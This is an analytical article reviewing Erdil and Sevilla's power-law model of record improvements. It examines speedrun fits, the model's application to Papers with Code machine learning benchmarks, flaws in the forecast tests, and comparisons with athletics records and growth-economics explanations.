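3. Repeat until the next record would fall after the forecast date.

Suppose a record stands at 1,000 seconds and the forecast is for eight weeks (56 days) ahead. The simulation draws waits of 20, 25 and 30 days, so new records arrive on days 20, 45 and 75, and only the first two fall within the forecast period. If those two improvements are 5 seconds and 3 seconds, the forecast is 992 seconds.

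Erdil and Sevilla ran a simulation from every record number between 15 and 45 in each category, for a total of 775 starting points. They started at 15 because the regressions are too noisy with fewer records. Over eight weeks, the simulated forecasts had an L2 error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for the no-change forecast, a 21% reduction (p < 10⁻⁶).

This solves the problem as Sevilla posed it, but the set-up favours forecasts of progress in several ways. For example, every category in the data reached at least 50 records, so at least five more records followed every starting point.

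Each forecast also starts on the day of a new record, which gives busy periods too much weight. If a game has ten records in ten days and then none for a year, nearly all of the forecasts start in those ten days, even though the quiet year contains almost all of the days. The no-change forecast would probably do better if the starting days were chosen at random.

The p-value has the same weakness as before, and the forecasts overlap more here. If two records are set a week apart, their eight-week forecasts cover seven of the same weeks.

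Erdil and Sevilla also give only the L2 error for this test, although L1 error tends to favour the no-change forecast over short periods. They didn't run the moving average or another forecast of progress over the same eight weeks, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the power law and how much from expecting records to fall.

The eight-week result isn't evidence for pooling, because the paper used separate regressions for both the size and the timing of improvements, each fitted to at least 15 records from a single category. Epoch AI's summary of the research, *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, instead describes the method as the random effects model combined with a model of timing.

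## Applying the model to machine learning benchmarks

Erdil and Sevilla next applied the model to machine learning benchmarks, where the series of records are much shorter. They kept the regression on record number and the pooling across series, but changed the scale on which they measured improvements and left out the model of timing. The adapted model therefore forecasts how much the next record will improve on the current one, but not when it will be set.

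### The Papers with Code data

The data came from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results from machine learning papers. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) describes it as a community project, launched in 2018, that let authors and third parties submit results. The site also had a tool that automatically extracted tables from papers.

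Erdil and Sevilla downloaded the site's results up to November 2021. They kept only metrics that run from 0% to 100%, such as accuracy, precision and error rate, which excluded game scores and other measures without a ceiling. They converted every result to an error rate, so that lower is always better.

The dataset has 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks. That is about 3.6 per benchmark, compared with about 68 per speedrun category, and the longest series has only 13 improvements. The series are probably short partly because most benchmarks were young. In their own collection of results, Ott and colleagues found that the number of benchmarks began to rise in 2013 and that the number with new records grew especially fast in 2017 and 2018. Many series would therefore have covered only three or four years by the cutoff.

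Errors in a leaderboard matter more when a series is this short. Suppose the records on a benchmark are error rates of 30%, 25%, 22% and 20%, but nobody submitted the 25% result. The first two improvements then look like one large improvement, and every later record is numbered one too low. A gap like this would hardly change the fit for a speedrun with 60 records, but here it removes one of the three improvements.

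Such gaps occur. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on systems that learn from networks, such as molecules or citation links. This turned up a few recent results that were missing from an established, manually updated leaderboard. Ritzert also warns that a leaderboard can merge results from different evaluation protocols. A score from an easier protocol can then look like a record and keep later, real records from being recognized.

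### An inclusion rule that doesn't fit the numbers

Erdil and Sevilla write that they included benchmarks with eight or more records. If "record" means a new best score, this can't be right. Each benchmark would have at least seven improvements, so the 435 benchmarks would have at least 3,045, almost twice as many as the dataset contains.

The size of the regression confirms the mismatch. Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to benchmarks with at least four records, holding back the last improvement on each. This left 967 improvements on 254 benchmarks, with only two from the smallest series. Adding back the 254 held-back improvements gives 1,221, which leaves 331 for the other 181 benchmarks, an average of fewer than two each.

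A likely explanation is that the threshold of eight counted every result on a benchmark's leaderboard, whether or not it was a new best. A leaderboard with eight results could easily have only three or four records. The paper doesn't confirm this, so anyone repeating the analysis should start from the data Erdil and Sevilla published, not the stated rule. The mismatch doesn't undermine the fit, because the minimum of four records agrees with the group sizes.

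### What became of Papers with Code

Papers with Code shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera, which has made it harder to extend the analysis past 2021. López-Moreno and colleagues say the lost data included historical benchmark tables and cannot be fully recovered.

Much of the site's data survives, though. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* includes the evaluation tables, in files that Hugging Face dates to the end of July. A forecaster could probably use them to extend many of the 2021 series by almost four years.

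Continuing them past that point is harder. Hugging Face announced that it would carry on the project, but López-Moreno and colleagues note that it requires models to be publicly available on its platform, whereas Papers with Code accepted results from anywhere. Records held by closed commercial models would therefore be missing.

*Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026), written by a Hugging Face engineer, describes paperswithcode.co, a newer site under the old name. The site launched in May 2026 and had about 3,000 evaluations after its first week. It accepts results from blog posts and code repositories as well as papers. Ritzert already calls it the best-known leaderboard in machine learning, but its early coverage was selective because it began with models that Hugging Face's own software library supports.

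### The equation in log-odds

For benchmark c, the model is:

log(L(R_t) − L(R_(t+1))) = α_c + β_c · log t + ε, where L(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Here R_t is the error rate of the t-th record, and L converts an error rate to log-odds. The difference inside the outer logarithm is the fall in log-odds from one record to the next. The other terms mean the same as in the speedrun model.

The equation is the same as for speedruns, except that log-odds replace the logarithm of the record. At low error rates this makes almost no difference, because 1 − p is close to 1. When the error rate falls from 2% to 1%, the log-odds fall by 0.703 and the plain logarithm falls by 0.693. The difference is larger at high error rates. When the error rate falls from 60% to 50%, the log-odds fall by 0.41 but the plain logarithm falls by only 0.18.

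To avoid overfitting, Erdil and Sevilla didn't try any other scale. This was sensible with so little data, although another scale might have given better forecasts.

### The fit

The fit gave an average α of −1.545 and an average β of −0.573, with a residual variance of 1.16. The typical improvement in log-odds therefore shrinks by 33% each time the record number doubles, compared with 48% in the fifty-record speedrun fit.

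The fit uses the same β for all 254 benchmarks. Erdil and Sevilla tried several versions of the model and found that setting the variance of β to practically zero made the fit more numerically stable without making the forecasts worse. Removing the variation in α instead made both the fit and the forecasts worse, so benchmarks clearly differ in the overall size of their improvements. With an average of only 3.8 observations per benchmark, it is hard to tell whether they also differ in how quickly those improvements shrink.

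Erdil and Sevilla also chose between versions partly by how well they forecast the held-back improvements, which a strict test would not have used until the end. The harm is probably small, since they report that the versions with and without variation in β did about equally well.

### A worked forecast

Suppose the fifth record on a benchmark is an error rate of 20%. For a benchmark with average coefficients, the median forecast for the sixth record is:

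- α + β · log 5 = −1.545 − 0.573 × 1.609 = −2.467
- fall in log-odds = e^(−2.467) = 0.085
- present log-odds = log(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.386
- next log-odds = −1.386 − 0.085 = −1.471
- next error rate = 1 / (1 + e^1.471) = 0.187

The error rate falls from 20% to about 18.7%. The table shows the same calculation for other record numbers, also starting from 20%.

| Record number t | Median fall in log-odds | Median next error rate |
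|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.213 | 16.8% |
| 2 | 0.143 | 17.8% |
| 5 | 0.085 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 0.057 | 19.1% |
| 13 | 0.049 | 19.2% |

For other starting records at t = 5, the median forecast is a drop from 50% to 47.9%, or from 5% to 4.6%.

The uncertainty is much larger than these small steps suggest. A residual variance of 1.16 means a standard deviation of 1.08, so about 95% of improvements should be within a factor of 8.3 of the median. If the fifth record is an error rate of 20%, this random variation alone puts the next one between about 19.8% and 11%.

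A benchmark's own history can shift the forecast. Since β is the same everywhere, the adjustment applies only to α, and its weight is:

w = V / (V + S² / n)

V is the variance of α across benchmarks (0.203), S² is the residual variance (1.16) and n is the number of past improvements. The weight w is 0.41 after four improvements and 0.26 after two. If the four improvements were typically twice as large as the average curve predicts, the model raises the next forecast by a factor of 2^0.41, or about 1.33. This changes the median forecast from 18.7% to 18.3%.

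### The test on each benchmark's last improvement

Erdil and Sevilla used the fitted model to forecast the improvement they had held back on each of the 254 benchmarks. They compared its forecasts with the no-change forecast and with those of a second random effects model in which improvements decay exponentially.

| Forecast | L2 error | L1 error |
|---|---|---|
| No-change | 24.04% | 16.9% |
| Exponential decay | 17.3% | 10.8% |
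| Power law | 16.93% | 10.61% |

On machine learning benchmarks, the power law's L2 error is 30% lower than that of the no-change forecast, and its L1 error is 37% lower. On speedruns, the reductions were only 4% and 23%. The L2 reduction is much larger on benchmarks because a few huge jumps dominated the speedrun errors. Squared L1 error was only about 5% of squared L2 error on speedruns, compared with about half on benchmarks.

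Erdil and Sevilla don't give a unit for these percentages, but they must be either differences in log-odds or proportional changes in the error rate. They can't be percentage points of the error rate, because the fit implies that the held-back improvements average a little under 0.2 in log-odds, which would change an error rate by at most about 5 points. Under either reading, for a record error rate of 20%, the no-change forecast would be off by roughly 3 percentage points on average and the power law by roughly 2.

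In a bootstrap of the 254 forecasts, the power law's lead over the no-change forecast was significant at p < 10⁻⁵. This p-value is more trustworthy than the one for speedruns, because each benchmark contributes a single forecast instead of about 59 that share the same coefficients. Some dependence between forecasts probably remains, since one new system can set records on several benchmarks.

### Power law or exponential decay

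The exponential version of the model replaces log t with t:

log(L(R_t) − L(R_(t+1))) = α_c + β_c · t + ε

The power law's errors are about 2% lower than those of this version on both measures.

Erdil and Sevilla make two remarks about this gap that are hard to reconcile. They say that the comparison is too noisy to show which model is better, but in the next sentence they say that the small differences in error become statistically significant at quite strict thresholds, because both models do poorly on the same benchmarks.

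The reasoning behind the second remark is sound in principle, but Erdil and Sevilla give no p-value for the power law against exponential decay, only for the power law against no change. They conclude overall that the data are inadequate to show whether improvements shrink as a power law or in some other way, although they later mention limited evidence for the power law. In its summary of the research, Epoch AI is closer to the cautious remark and says the paper does not provide definitive evidence of power-law decay on benchmarks.

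The cautious reading is better because the test covers the part of the curve where the two models hardly differ. An exponential curve that matches the fitted power law at the first and fourth improvements also nearly matches it at the fifth. Starting from an error rate of 20%, the power law gives a median of 18.7% after the fifth improvement, and the exponential curve gives 18.8%. Random variation in a single improvement is many times larger than this difference.

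The difference matters only in long forecasts. After ten more improvements, each at its median, the error rate falls from 20% to about 12% under the power law, but only to about 16% under the exponential curve. The longest benchmark series in the data has 13 improvements, and most are far shorter, so very few could show which curve is right over ten improvements. The test also forecast only one improvement per benchmark.

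Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Erdil and Sevilla suggest that speedruns might follow a power law because of a "resource overhang", meaning that players initially put far more effort into a game than its difficulty requires. Once the overhang is gone, improvements might switch to exponential decay. An equation from growth economics, in which the rate of improvement depends on the current record and the resources spent on beating it, can produce such a switch, but it fitted the speedrun data poorly, so they doubt this explanation. They also say it is unclear whether benchmarks should differ from speedruns in this respect.

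### How much of the gain comes from the curve

The exponential model was the only other model compared that predicted progress. Erdil and Sevilla explain that the short series made it hard to construct a good moving average for comparison. They also didn't report a linear trend or a constant typical improvement, although both need very little data and every benchmark in the test had at least two earlier improvements to average.

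Their error table contains enough information to work out how one such rival would have done, a calculation that Erdil and Sevilla don't make. Since the L1 error of the no-change forecast is the average improvement, the standard deviation of the improvements is:

√(24.04² − 16.9²) = 17.1

Predicting an improvement of 16.9% on every benchmark would have given an L2 error of 17.1%, the standard deviation of the improvements. This is slightly better than the exponential model (17.3%) and slightly worse than the power law (16.93%). The constant forecast would have achieved about 98% of the power law's reduction in L2 error relative to the no-change forecast.

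The comparison favors the constant, because a forecaster could not have known the average of the held-back improvements in advance and would have had to estimate it from earlier improvements, which were larger. Under the fitted curve, a benchmark's earlier improvements are on average roughly 1.6 times as large as its last one. A constant too high by that factor would have had an L2 error of about 20%, clearly worse than the power law's. Knowing that improvements shrink is therefore useful, but a forecaster could also account for this with a cruder rule, such as predicting somewhat less than the past average.

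The L2 measure may also put the power law at a disadvantage. If Erdil and Sevilla forecast the median improvement, their forecasts would tend to be below the mean, which is the best target for L2 error. The median is the best target for L1 error, but the published figures don't show a constant's L1 error. Comparing the power law directly with a constant on the same 254 benchmarks would resolve this, and would be a much harder test than comparing it with the no-change forecast.

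### Forecasts without dates

The test also has limits, due to its design, that Erdil and Sevilla don't discuss. Like the speedrun test, it measures only the size of improvements that occurred, so the no-change forecast could never have been right.

The model predicts the value of the next record, but a forecaster usually needs to predict the best error rate at a future date, such as a year from now. Suppose the record is 20% and there is a 30% chance that anyone will beat it within the year. The model's median of 18.7% for the next record then applies only in that 30% of cases, and in the rest the best error rate stays at 20%.

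Erdil and Sevilla modeled the timing of speedrun records but didn't extend that model to benchmarks, which they list as a subject for further work. Without such a model, the forecast is the same whether the next record arrives in a month or in five years. The test also treats a benchmark that researchers abandoned in 2017 the same as one with a new record in 2021, because it covers only the last improvement on each benchmark and ignores any later years without one.

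The benchmark sample also favours progress, as the speedrun sample did, because the test excluded 181 of the 435 benchmarks for having too few improvements.

Erdil and Sevilla didn't split the benchmarks by date, so this test has the same flaw as the one on speedruns. Results from 2021 on one benchmark could influence the forecast of a record set in 2016 on another.

This advantage is probably modest, because the later results could affect the forecast only through the coefficients that all benchmarks share. It would matter more if the typical size of improvements had changed between 2016 and 2021. A stricter test would fit the model to everything published before a chosen date and forecast only what came afterwards. It could also include the benchmarks on which no new record appeared, which would make the comparison with the no-change forecast fairer.

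### The evidence for shrinking improvements

The estimated decay comes from the fit, not the forecasting test, so it doesn't depend on any of these comparisons. The average β is −0.573 with a standard error of 0.058, which puts it about ten standard errors below zero. An estimate this far from zero would be extremely unlikely if improvements in log-odds stayed the same size from record to record. Even if dependence between benchmarks made the true standard error three times as large, β would still be more than three standard errors below zero.

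A negative β means that the steps in log-odds shrink. This is a stronger finding than shrinking steps in percentage points, because equal steps in log-odds already produce smaller and smaller steps in percentage points when the error rate is below 50%.

It is less certain that improvements keep shrinking at the same rate throughout a series. As with speedruns, a weak first result could make the early shrinkage look too steep, and first improvements are 254 of the 967 observations here. Refitting the model without them would show how much of the shrinkage they account for.

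## What breaks between speedruns and benchmarks

A forecaster could carry three things over from speedruns to benchmarks: the shape of the curve, its coefficients, and the evidence that the curve forecasts well. Any one of these can fail to transfer even if the others transfer. For instance, benchmark improvements might follow a power law with quite different coefficients, or a power law that forecasts speedruns well might forecast benchmarks badly.

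Erdil and Sevilla took only the power-law form from speedruns. They estimated new coefficients from benchmark data, and their new test barely separated the power law from exponential decay. The case for a power law over other decreasing curves therefore rests mostly on evidence from speedruns, and its strength depends on how closely benchmarks resemble speedruns.

### The coefficients

The table shows the median improvement under each fit, measured as the decrease in the logarithm of the record time for speedruns and in log-odds for benchmarks.

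| Record number t | Speedruns, ten-record fit | Speedruns, fifty-record fit | Benchmarks | Benchmarks ÷ ten-record fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.213 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.143 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.085 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 0.0066 | 0.0097 | 0.057 | 8.6 |

Using the speedrun coefficients on a benchmark would seriously underestimate its progress. If the fifth record is an error rate of 20%, the benchmark fit predicts 18.7% for the next record, while the ten-record speedrun fit predicts 19.7%. With the speedrun coefficients, the benchmark would need about ten more records to reach 18.7%.

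Part of the gap comes from the difference in scales, which nearly agree only at low error rates. For small changes, the fall in the logarithm of an error rate p is about (1 − p) times the fall in log-odds. The benchmark figure of 0.085 at t = 5 therefore corresponds to about 0.081 on the speedrun scale if the error rate is 5%, 0.043 if it is 50%, and 0.018 if it is 80%. The ten-record speedrun fit gives 0.016, so the fivefold gap shrinks to less than threefold at an error rate of 50% and almost disappears at 80%.

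The difference in slopes is harder to explain away. The 95% confidence interval for the average β on benchmarks runs from −0.686 to −0.460, well separated from both speedrun intervals. Putting benchmarks on the speedrun scale would widen the difference, because 1 − p rises as the error rate falls, which would make later improvements look larger relative to early ones. Comparing series of equal length probably wouldn't narrow it either, because the shorter fit gave the steeper slope on speedruns, and most benchmark series are shorter still.

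Only the scatter around the line hardly changes. Its standard deviation is 0.89 and 1.07 in the two speedrun fits and 1.08 in the benchmark fit, so a forecaster with no benchmark data could have estimated the width of the forecast range from speedruns, but not its centre.

### What changed in the move

Erdil and Sevilla changed the scale, the length of the series and the treatment of β all at once, so it is difficult to say why the slopes differ. One way to separate these effects would be to cut each speedrun series to its first four or five records, apply the benchmark procedure, and see whether it recovers the curve in the full series. Their speedrun tests with three and five records come close to this but don't include the exponential curve.

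Having fewer improvements per series affects the slope estimate most. Given the scatter in the benchmark fit, a regression on a single series of 49 improvements would estimate the slope with a standard error of about 0.17. With 12 improvements, the most that any benchmark in the fit has, the standard error rises to about 0.43. With four, which is close to the average, it is about 1.0, nearly twice the slope itself.

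This is why a spread of zero in β is weak evidence that benchmarks share a slope. Erdil and Sevilla set the spread to zero partly because the best estimate seemed close to zero. But the slopes in the ten-record speedrun fit had a standard deviation of 0.33. If benchmarks vary as much, one whose slope is a standard deviation flatter than average would have improvements about 2.2 times as large as the forecast at t = 10.

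Because the benchmark series were short, the test also left out two forecasting methods, the separate regressions and the moving average. Omitting the regressions probably made little difference, since on speedruns they hardly beat the no-change forecast when fitted to only three records. Omitting the moving average matters more, because it was the only alternative on speedruns that forecast progress without assuming a power law.

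The missing model of when records fall could have come from athletics. *A Simple Random Walk Model for Predicting Track and Field World Records* separately models whether the record falls in each period and, if so, by how much. The probability that it falls can change over time. Applied to benchmarks, this approach would include the years without a new record, which the benchmark test left out.

### Random search and the gaps between records

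Whether the power law should hold for benchmarks depends on why it holds for speedruns. The simplest explanation is repeated random search, in which attempts are independent and have equal odds, so records fall only because people keep trying.

Suppose 10% of attempts would beat the current record. Beating it then takes ten attempts on average. The new record is equally likely to land anywhere within that 10%, so on average about 5% of attempts would beat it, and the next record takes about twenty attempts. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the wait grows with each record by a factor of e (about 2.7) rather than 2, because an exceptionally good record is very rarely beaten.

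The exact distribution of the wait is simple. If attempt number N sets a record, the probability that the next one takes more than k further attempts is:

P(wait > k) = N / (N + k)

After a record on the hundredth attempt, the next one has an even chance of taking more than 100 further attempts and a 9% chance of taking more than 1,000. Very long waits are so common that the average wait is infinite, as Wergen notes.

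If attempts came at a constant rate and the first gap between records lasted a week, the twelfth would last more than a thousand years. Real gaps grow slowly if at all, and Erdil and Sevilla say that looking at the speedrun and benchmark series is enough to reject the model without a statistical test.

A commenter on *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning* suggested a different rule, under which each attempt has the same chance of beating the current record, no matter how good that record is. With a steady flow of attempts, this would produce steady gaps between records. But players would have to improve just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of beating the record, and the rule doesn't explain why they would.

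Random search can also keep the average gap between records roughly constant in the long run if the number of attempts grows exponentially. The economist Charles Jones proposed a version in 2021 in which people search through combinations of known recipes. Each new recipe doubles the number of possible combinations, so ten recipes have 1,024 and twenty have about a million.

Erdil and Sevilla doubt this explanation because it is too flexible. If a modeller can choose both the distribution of results and the rate of attempts, random search can reproduce any series of falling records, so a good fit is not evidence that random search is the cause. This objection is strong when the records are the only data, but it would be weaker if someone could count attempts independently, because the modeller could no longer choose the rate.

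Berdahl and colleagues provide a partial check using their 171 series of records. If a population of competitors grows exponentially and each competitor is a random draw, the waits between records should follow an exponential distribution. They could reject that distribution in about 35% of the series. Even in the others, the waits implied population growth of at most 0.8%, which they thought too small to be the whole explanation.

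### The link to the Gumbel distribution

Erdil and Sevilla also worked backwards from the power law, asking which distribution of attempts would produce it under random search. Since each record is about e times rarer than the last, record number t should be roughly as good as the best e^(−t) of attempts. If β is exactly −1, the share of attempts with a log time of x or less must then be:

P(log time ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−(x − c) / A))

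Here c is a constant and A is e^α, the typical size of the first improvement. This is a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for extreme values such as the highest flood in a year. Its tail is very thin on the side of fast times, so even a huge number of attempts improves the record only slightly. With A = 0.083 from the fifty-record fit, the record time falls by 5.6% each time the record number doubles.

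The 95% confidence interval for the fifty-record slope includes −1, so the longer speedrun histories are compatible with a Gumbel distribution. The benchmark slope is much too shallow to fit one. Random search could produce that slope only if exceptionally good results were more common on benchmarks than the Gumbel distribution allows. In that case, the two domains would not share a distribution that could justify applying coefficients from one to the other.

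More importantly, the link assumes random search, which the gaps between records contradict. It is useful for describing the curve but gives no independent reason to expect a power law. Erdil and Sevilla say the link may mean revising the findings of an earlier model of athletics records that Sevilla co-wrote. That model assumed a Gumbel distribution for the records themselves instead of their logarithms.

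### Jones's growth equation and the resource overhang

A different kind of explanation starts from effort. Erdil and Sevilla take an equation from Jones's 1995 work on economic growth:

dS/S ∼ −S^(−φ) · I^λ

S is the current record and I is the amount of resources people spend to improve it. The left side is the record's proportional rate of change. The exponent λ determines how much adding resources helps, and φ determines how progress depends on the current record. Because S falls over time, φ must be negative for progress to get harder.

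This can produce a power law when resources are constant. If θ = −φ, S^(−θ) grows linearly over time, so the record eventually falls in proportion to time^(−1/θ). The proportional improvement in each period is then about 1/(θ · time). If records arrive at a steady rate, record number is proportional to time, and the improvements follow a power law in record number with β = −1, close to the −0.934 in the fifty-record speedrun fit.

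If resources grow by a fixed percentage each year, then in the long run this growth offsets the increasing difficulty, and the record falls by the same proportion every year.

The "resource overhang", an initial excess of effort over difficulty, connects these two cases. While it lasts, further growth in effort matters little and the improvements shrink as a power law. Once it is gone, progress depends on new resources and the record falls exponentially, so proportional improvements stop shrinking (β = 0). In the exponential-decay model from the benchmark test, by contrast, the improvements themselves keep shrinking by a fixed proportion.

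The benchmark slope of −0.573 lies between −1 and 0, as it would if resources for machine learning were growing fast enough to offset part of the rising difficulty. In that case, a slowdown in spending would make improvements shrink faster, and a curve fitted during a boom would overestimate later progress. However, the slope could have other causes, such as the choice of log-odds and the unreliable first results on many leaderboards.

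Erdil and Sevilla doubt the explanation because the equation fitted the speedrun data poorly. But nobody has a full count of attempts, so the poor fit could also come from a poor measure of effort. Machine learning might be a better test of the equation, since developers' spending on compute is easier to estimate than players' hours of practice.

### Athletics as a third domain

Researchers forecast athletics records long before anyone forecast speedrun records, and they settled on different curves. *The Citius End* (Berthelot, Thibault and colleagues, 2008) analysed 3,263 world records in 147 Olympic events from 1896 to 2007. It divided each event's history into periods and fitted each period with a curve that approaches a limit exponentially. It estimated that the average record stood at 75% of its limit in 1896 and 99% in 2007. The average improvement per record fell from 2.4% in the first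 30 years to 1.0% in the last ten.

Berthelot and colleagues' curves explain about 91% of the variation within a period, but this is weaker evidence for exponential decay than it seems. A period has only about nine records on average, each curve has its own limit and curvature, and the procedure places the breaks between periods where the fit is best. They didn't test the curves on later records. They forecast that half of all records would be within 0.05% of their limits by 2027, with an interval from 2002 to 2120, which begins before the paper appeared.

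The periods capture new phases of progress, which the speedrun model leaves out. Athletics events have about 2.5 periods on average, so new phases are normal in athletics. Only a few of the 25 speedrun series had a clear trend break.

Even within running, one curve may not suit every event. Smith (1988), in *Forecasting Records by Maximum Likelihood*, found that the mile record improved linearly from 1931 onwards, but that marathon records improved steadily only until 1965 and slowly afterwards. A linear trend also cannot continue forever. *Has Athletic Performance Reached its Peak?* describes one fitted to 100-metre records that eventually predicts a time of zero seconds.

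Smith's method also extracts more information from a short series than a regression on record number can. It treats a year without a new record as censored data, meaning that the year's best performance is known only to be no better than the existing record. In Smith's comparison, a normal distribution of performances did at least as well as the extreme-value distributions, which include the Gumbel, so these athletics records give no special support to the Gumbel link.

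Luck plays a larger part in athletics than in speedrunning. *Statistics of records* notes that athletes whose abilities never improve will still set new records from time to time, and finds true improvement in only 20–50% of the athletic disciplines whose world records it examines. Berdahl and colleagues also found that the New York marathon course record fell by 15% in its first five years and by only another 5% over the next 40, and that in several major marathons the top 100 times of recent years look much like draws from one distribution.

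Random search predicts this behaviour, so it may be a reasonable approximation for a mature sport, even though it fails for speedruns and benchmarks. However, the athletes are far from independent draws, since four women set 48 of the 55 pole vault records in the data.

Athletics also shows that a forecast can beat the no-change forecast and still miss most of the improvement. Science News' *Setting Records Randomly* compares forecasts made in 1982 for six men's running records with the actual records in 1997. The forecasts were closer than the no-change forecast in every event except the 1,000 metres, where the record didn't fall. In the other five, they predicted only 7% to 36% of the improvement. For the 10,000 metres, they predicted an improvement of 3.8 seconds, but the record fell by 54.6 seconds.

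### The objection to speedruns as a model of technology

A commenter on Sevilla's 2021 analysis objected that speedruns and technology have different structures. In many games, the best run is less than three times as fast as the first, so total improvement seems limited to about three- or fourfold, whereas technologies have improved by several orders of magnitude. The commenter therefore doubted that we could learn much about technical progress from speedruns, and recommended S-shaped curves for the speedruns themselves.

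The later fits support the factual part of this objection. With the benchmark coefficients, 13 median improvements cut the odds of an error by a factor of about 3, while with the fifty-record coefficients, a whole speedrun history of 49 median improvements makes the run only about 1.5 times as fast.

Berdahl and colleagues found the same ordering across a wider set of domains. Records improved slowest in sports, then in games, then in biological evolution experiments, and fastest in technology. Technology was also the only domain where records tended to accelerate. Some technologies, including supercomputers, grew exponentially at a steady rate, so their proportional improvements didn't shrink. A power law with the speedrun slope would forecast these technologies badly, even if it forecast games well.

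Some of the contrast comes from what people choose to measure. Suppose nobody can finish a game in less than 900 seconds because it has scenes that players cannot skip. Cutting the record from 1,000 seconds to 990 saves 1% of the total time but 10% of the time that players can save. An error rate already leaves out the tasks that a system gets right, so its proportional improvements look larger. Subtracting the minimum time from speedrun records would make the two kinds of record more comparable, but the minimum usually isn't known. The adjustment also wouldn't explain why supercomputers kept improving at a steady rate.

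The main reply to the objection is that speedruns have long histories in a single unit, so they can be used to compare forecasting methods that a dozen records are too few to distinguish. Epoch AI also gives this as the reason for studying them. It is a good reason to use speedruns to learn about methods. For example, the finding that pooling helps most when series are short follows largely from the statistics of small samples, so it should apply to benchmarks too. But it is not a reason to expect the same rate of decay, or even the same curve, in machine learning.

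Another commenter proposed a better comparison, tool-assisted speedruns, in which software lets a player enter inputs too precise for human fingers. Ordinary records depend on both discovering new techniques and executing them, so a good idea may take thousands of attempts to produce a faster time. Tool-assisted records remove most of that delay. Sevilla agreed that they would be worth studying. A power law in those records would be more relevant to benchmarks because it would describe how discoveries accumulate, with much less influence from human reflexes.

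## Ceilings and sudden jumps

The exponent β sets how quickly improvements shrink. If β is below −1, they shrink fast enough that even infinitely many add up to a finite total, and the record approaches a floor. Otherwise, the total grows without limit. Erdil and Sevilla used this threshold to argue that machine learning benchmarks were far from saturated.

### Why −1 is the dividing line

Under the power law, the typical improvement at record number t is A·t^β. To see whether these improvements add up to a finite total, we can group them into blocks that double in length: the 1st, the 2nd and 3rd, the 4th to 7th, the 8th to 15th, and so on.

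The number of improvements doubles from one block to the next. Each improvement is about 2^β times as large as its counterpart in the previous block, because the record number has roughly doubled. The total for a block therefore changes by a factor of about 2 × 2^β, or 2^(1+β).

When β is −1, this factor is 1, so every block adds about the same amount and the total grows without limit. When β is −2, each block adds about half as much as the one before, and the total stays finite, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. The total is finite for any β below −1, because the factor is then below 1. When β is above −1, each block adds more than the one before.

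| Fit | β | Factor from block to block | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedruns, first ten records | −1.297 | 0.81 | Finite |
| Speedruns, first fifty records | −0.934 | 1.05 | Unlimited |
| Benchmarks | −0.573 | 1.34 | Unlimited |

Erdil and Sevilla reach the same result with an integral. If t can take any value instead of only whole numbers, the record after T steps is:

log R_T = log R_1 − A · (T^(β+1) − 1) / (β + 1)

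The record levels off at R_1 · e^(A/(β+1)) when β < −1, because T^(β+1) shrinks towards zero. When β > −1, T^(β+1) grows without limit and the record falls towards zero. The record also falls towards zero when β = −1, but very slowly, because the formula becomes log R_T = log R_1 − A · log T.

### Floors in speedrunning

Suppose a category has a first record of 1,000 seconds and the average coefficients from the ten-record fit. If every improvement is the median size, the record approaches a floor of about 594 seconds. It does so slowly, and the fiftieth record would still be about 682 seconds. Luck can move the floor but can't remove it. Mean improvements are about 1.5 times as large as median ones, so using them lowers the floor to about 460 seconds but leaves β unchanged.

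The fifty-record fit has no floor, so it predicts that the record will eventually fall below any time above zero. But at the median rate, it would take about 520 records to halve the first record time and over 5 million to cut it to a tenth. In practice, a category with β = −0.934 would look much like one that is levelling off. The prediction can't hold forever, because no one can finish a game in zero seconds.

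Erdil and Sevilla don't claim to know whether the typical speedrun has a floor above zero. In the fifty-record fit, the slopes have a standard deviation of about 0.09, which would give nearly a quarter of categories a slope below −1. In their conclusion, they still describe speedruns as arguably close to saturation.

### The claim that benchmarks were far from saturated

If the log-odds on a benchmark fall without limit, the error rate approaches zero. Erdil and Sevilla round the benchmark slope to −0.5 and conclude that these benchmarks were generally far from their irreducible error, the lowest error rate any system can reach. They reason that improvements would shrink much faster near that limit, and they saw no sign of this in their data.

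They also suspect that most benchmarks have an irreducible error above zero. If so, the rate of improvement they measured could not last, and progress should slow as systems approach that limit.

Epoch AI draws this conclusion from power-law decay, but exponential decay did almost as well in the forecasting test and implies the opposite. If each improvement is smaller than the last by a fixed proportion, the improvements add up to a finite total, so every benchmark has a floor. For example, if a benchmark's fifth record is an error rate of 20%, an exponential curve that matches the fitted power law at the first and fourth improvements would level off at about 15%, while the power law would continue towards zero.

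Even if the power law is right, a benchmark would need far more records to approach zero error than the 14 in the longest series in the data. Starting from that 20% error rate, it would reach 1% at around its 140th record if every improvement were equal to the median, or around its 54th if every improvement were equal to the mean.

### Can a dozen records reveal a floor?

Speedruns give some reason for doubt. A forecaster using the ten-record fit would have concluded that the typical category had a floor, but the fifty-record fit reversed that conclusion. This happened even with 25 categories pooled, and most benchmark histories have fewer than ten records.

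A floor is also hard to detect from a distance. Suppose a share f of a benchmark's tasks have wrong answer keys that no system can match, and p is the error rate on the whole benchmark. A small improvement on the valid tasks then lowers the log-odds of p by only a fraction of the fall on the valid tasks:

(p − f) / (p · (1 − f))

With f at 5%, the effect is small until the error rate gets close to the floor.

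| Error rate on the whole benchmark | Step in log-odds, relative to the step on valid tasks |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 6% | 0.18 |

At an error rate of 20%, which is four times the floor, each improvement is only 21% smaller than it would be without the faulty tasks. Random variation routinely changes the size of an improvement by much more than that. Even a forecaster who already knew how large the improvements should be would need about 80 of them on a single benchmark to tell a 21% reduction from chance.

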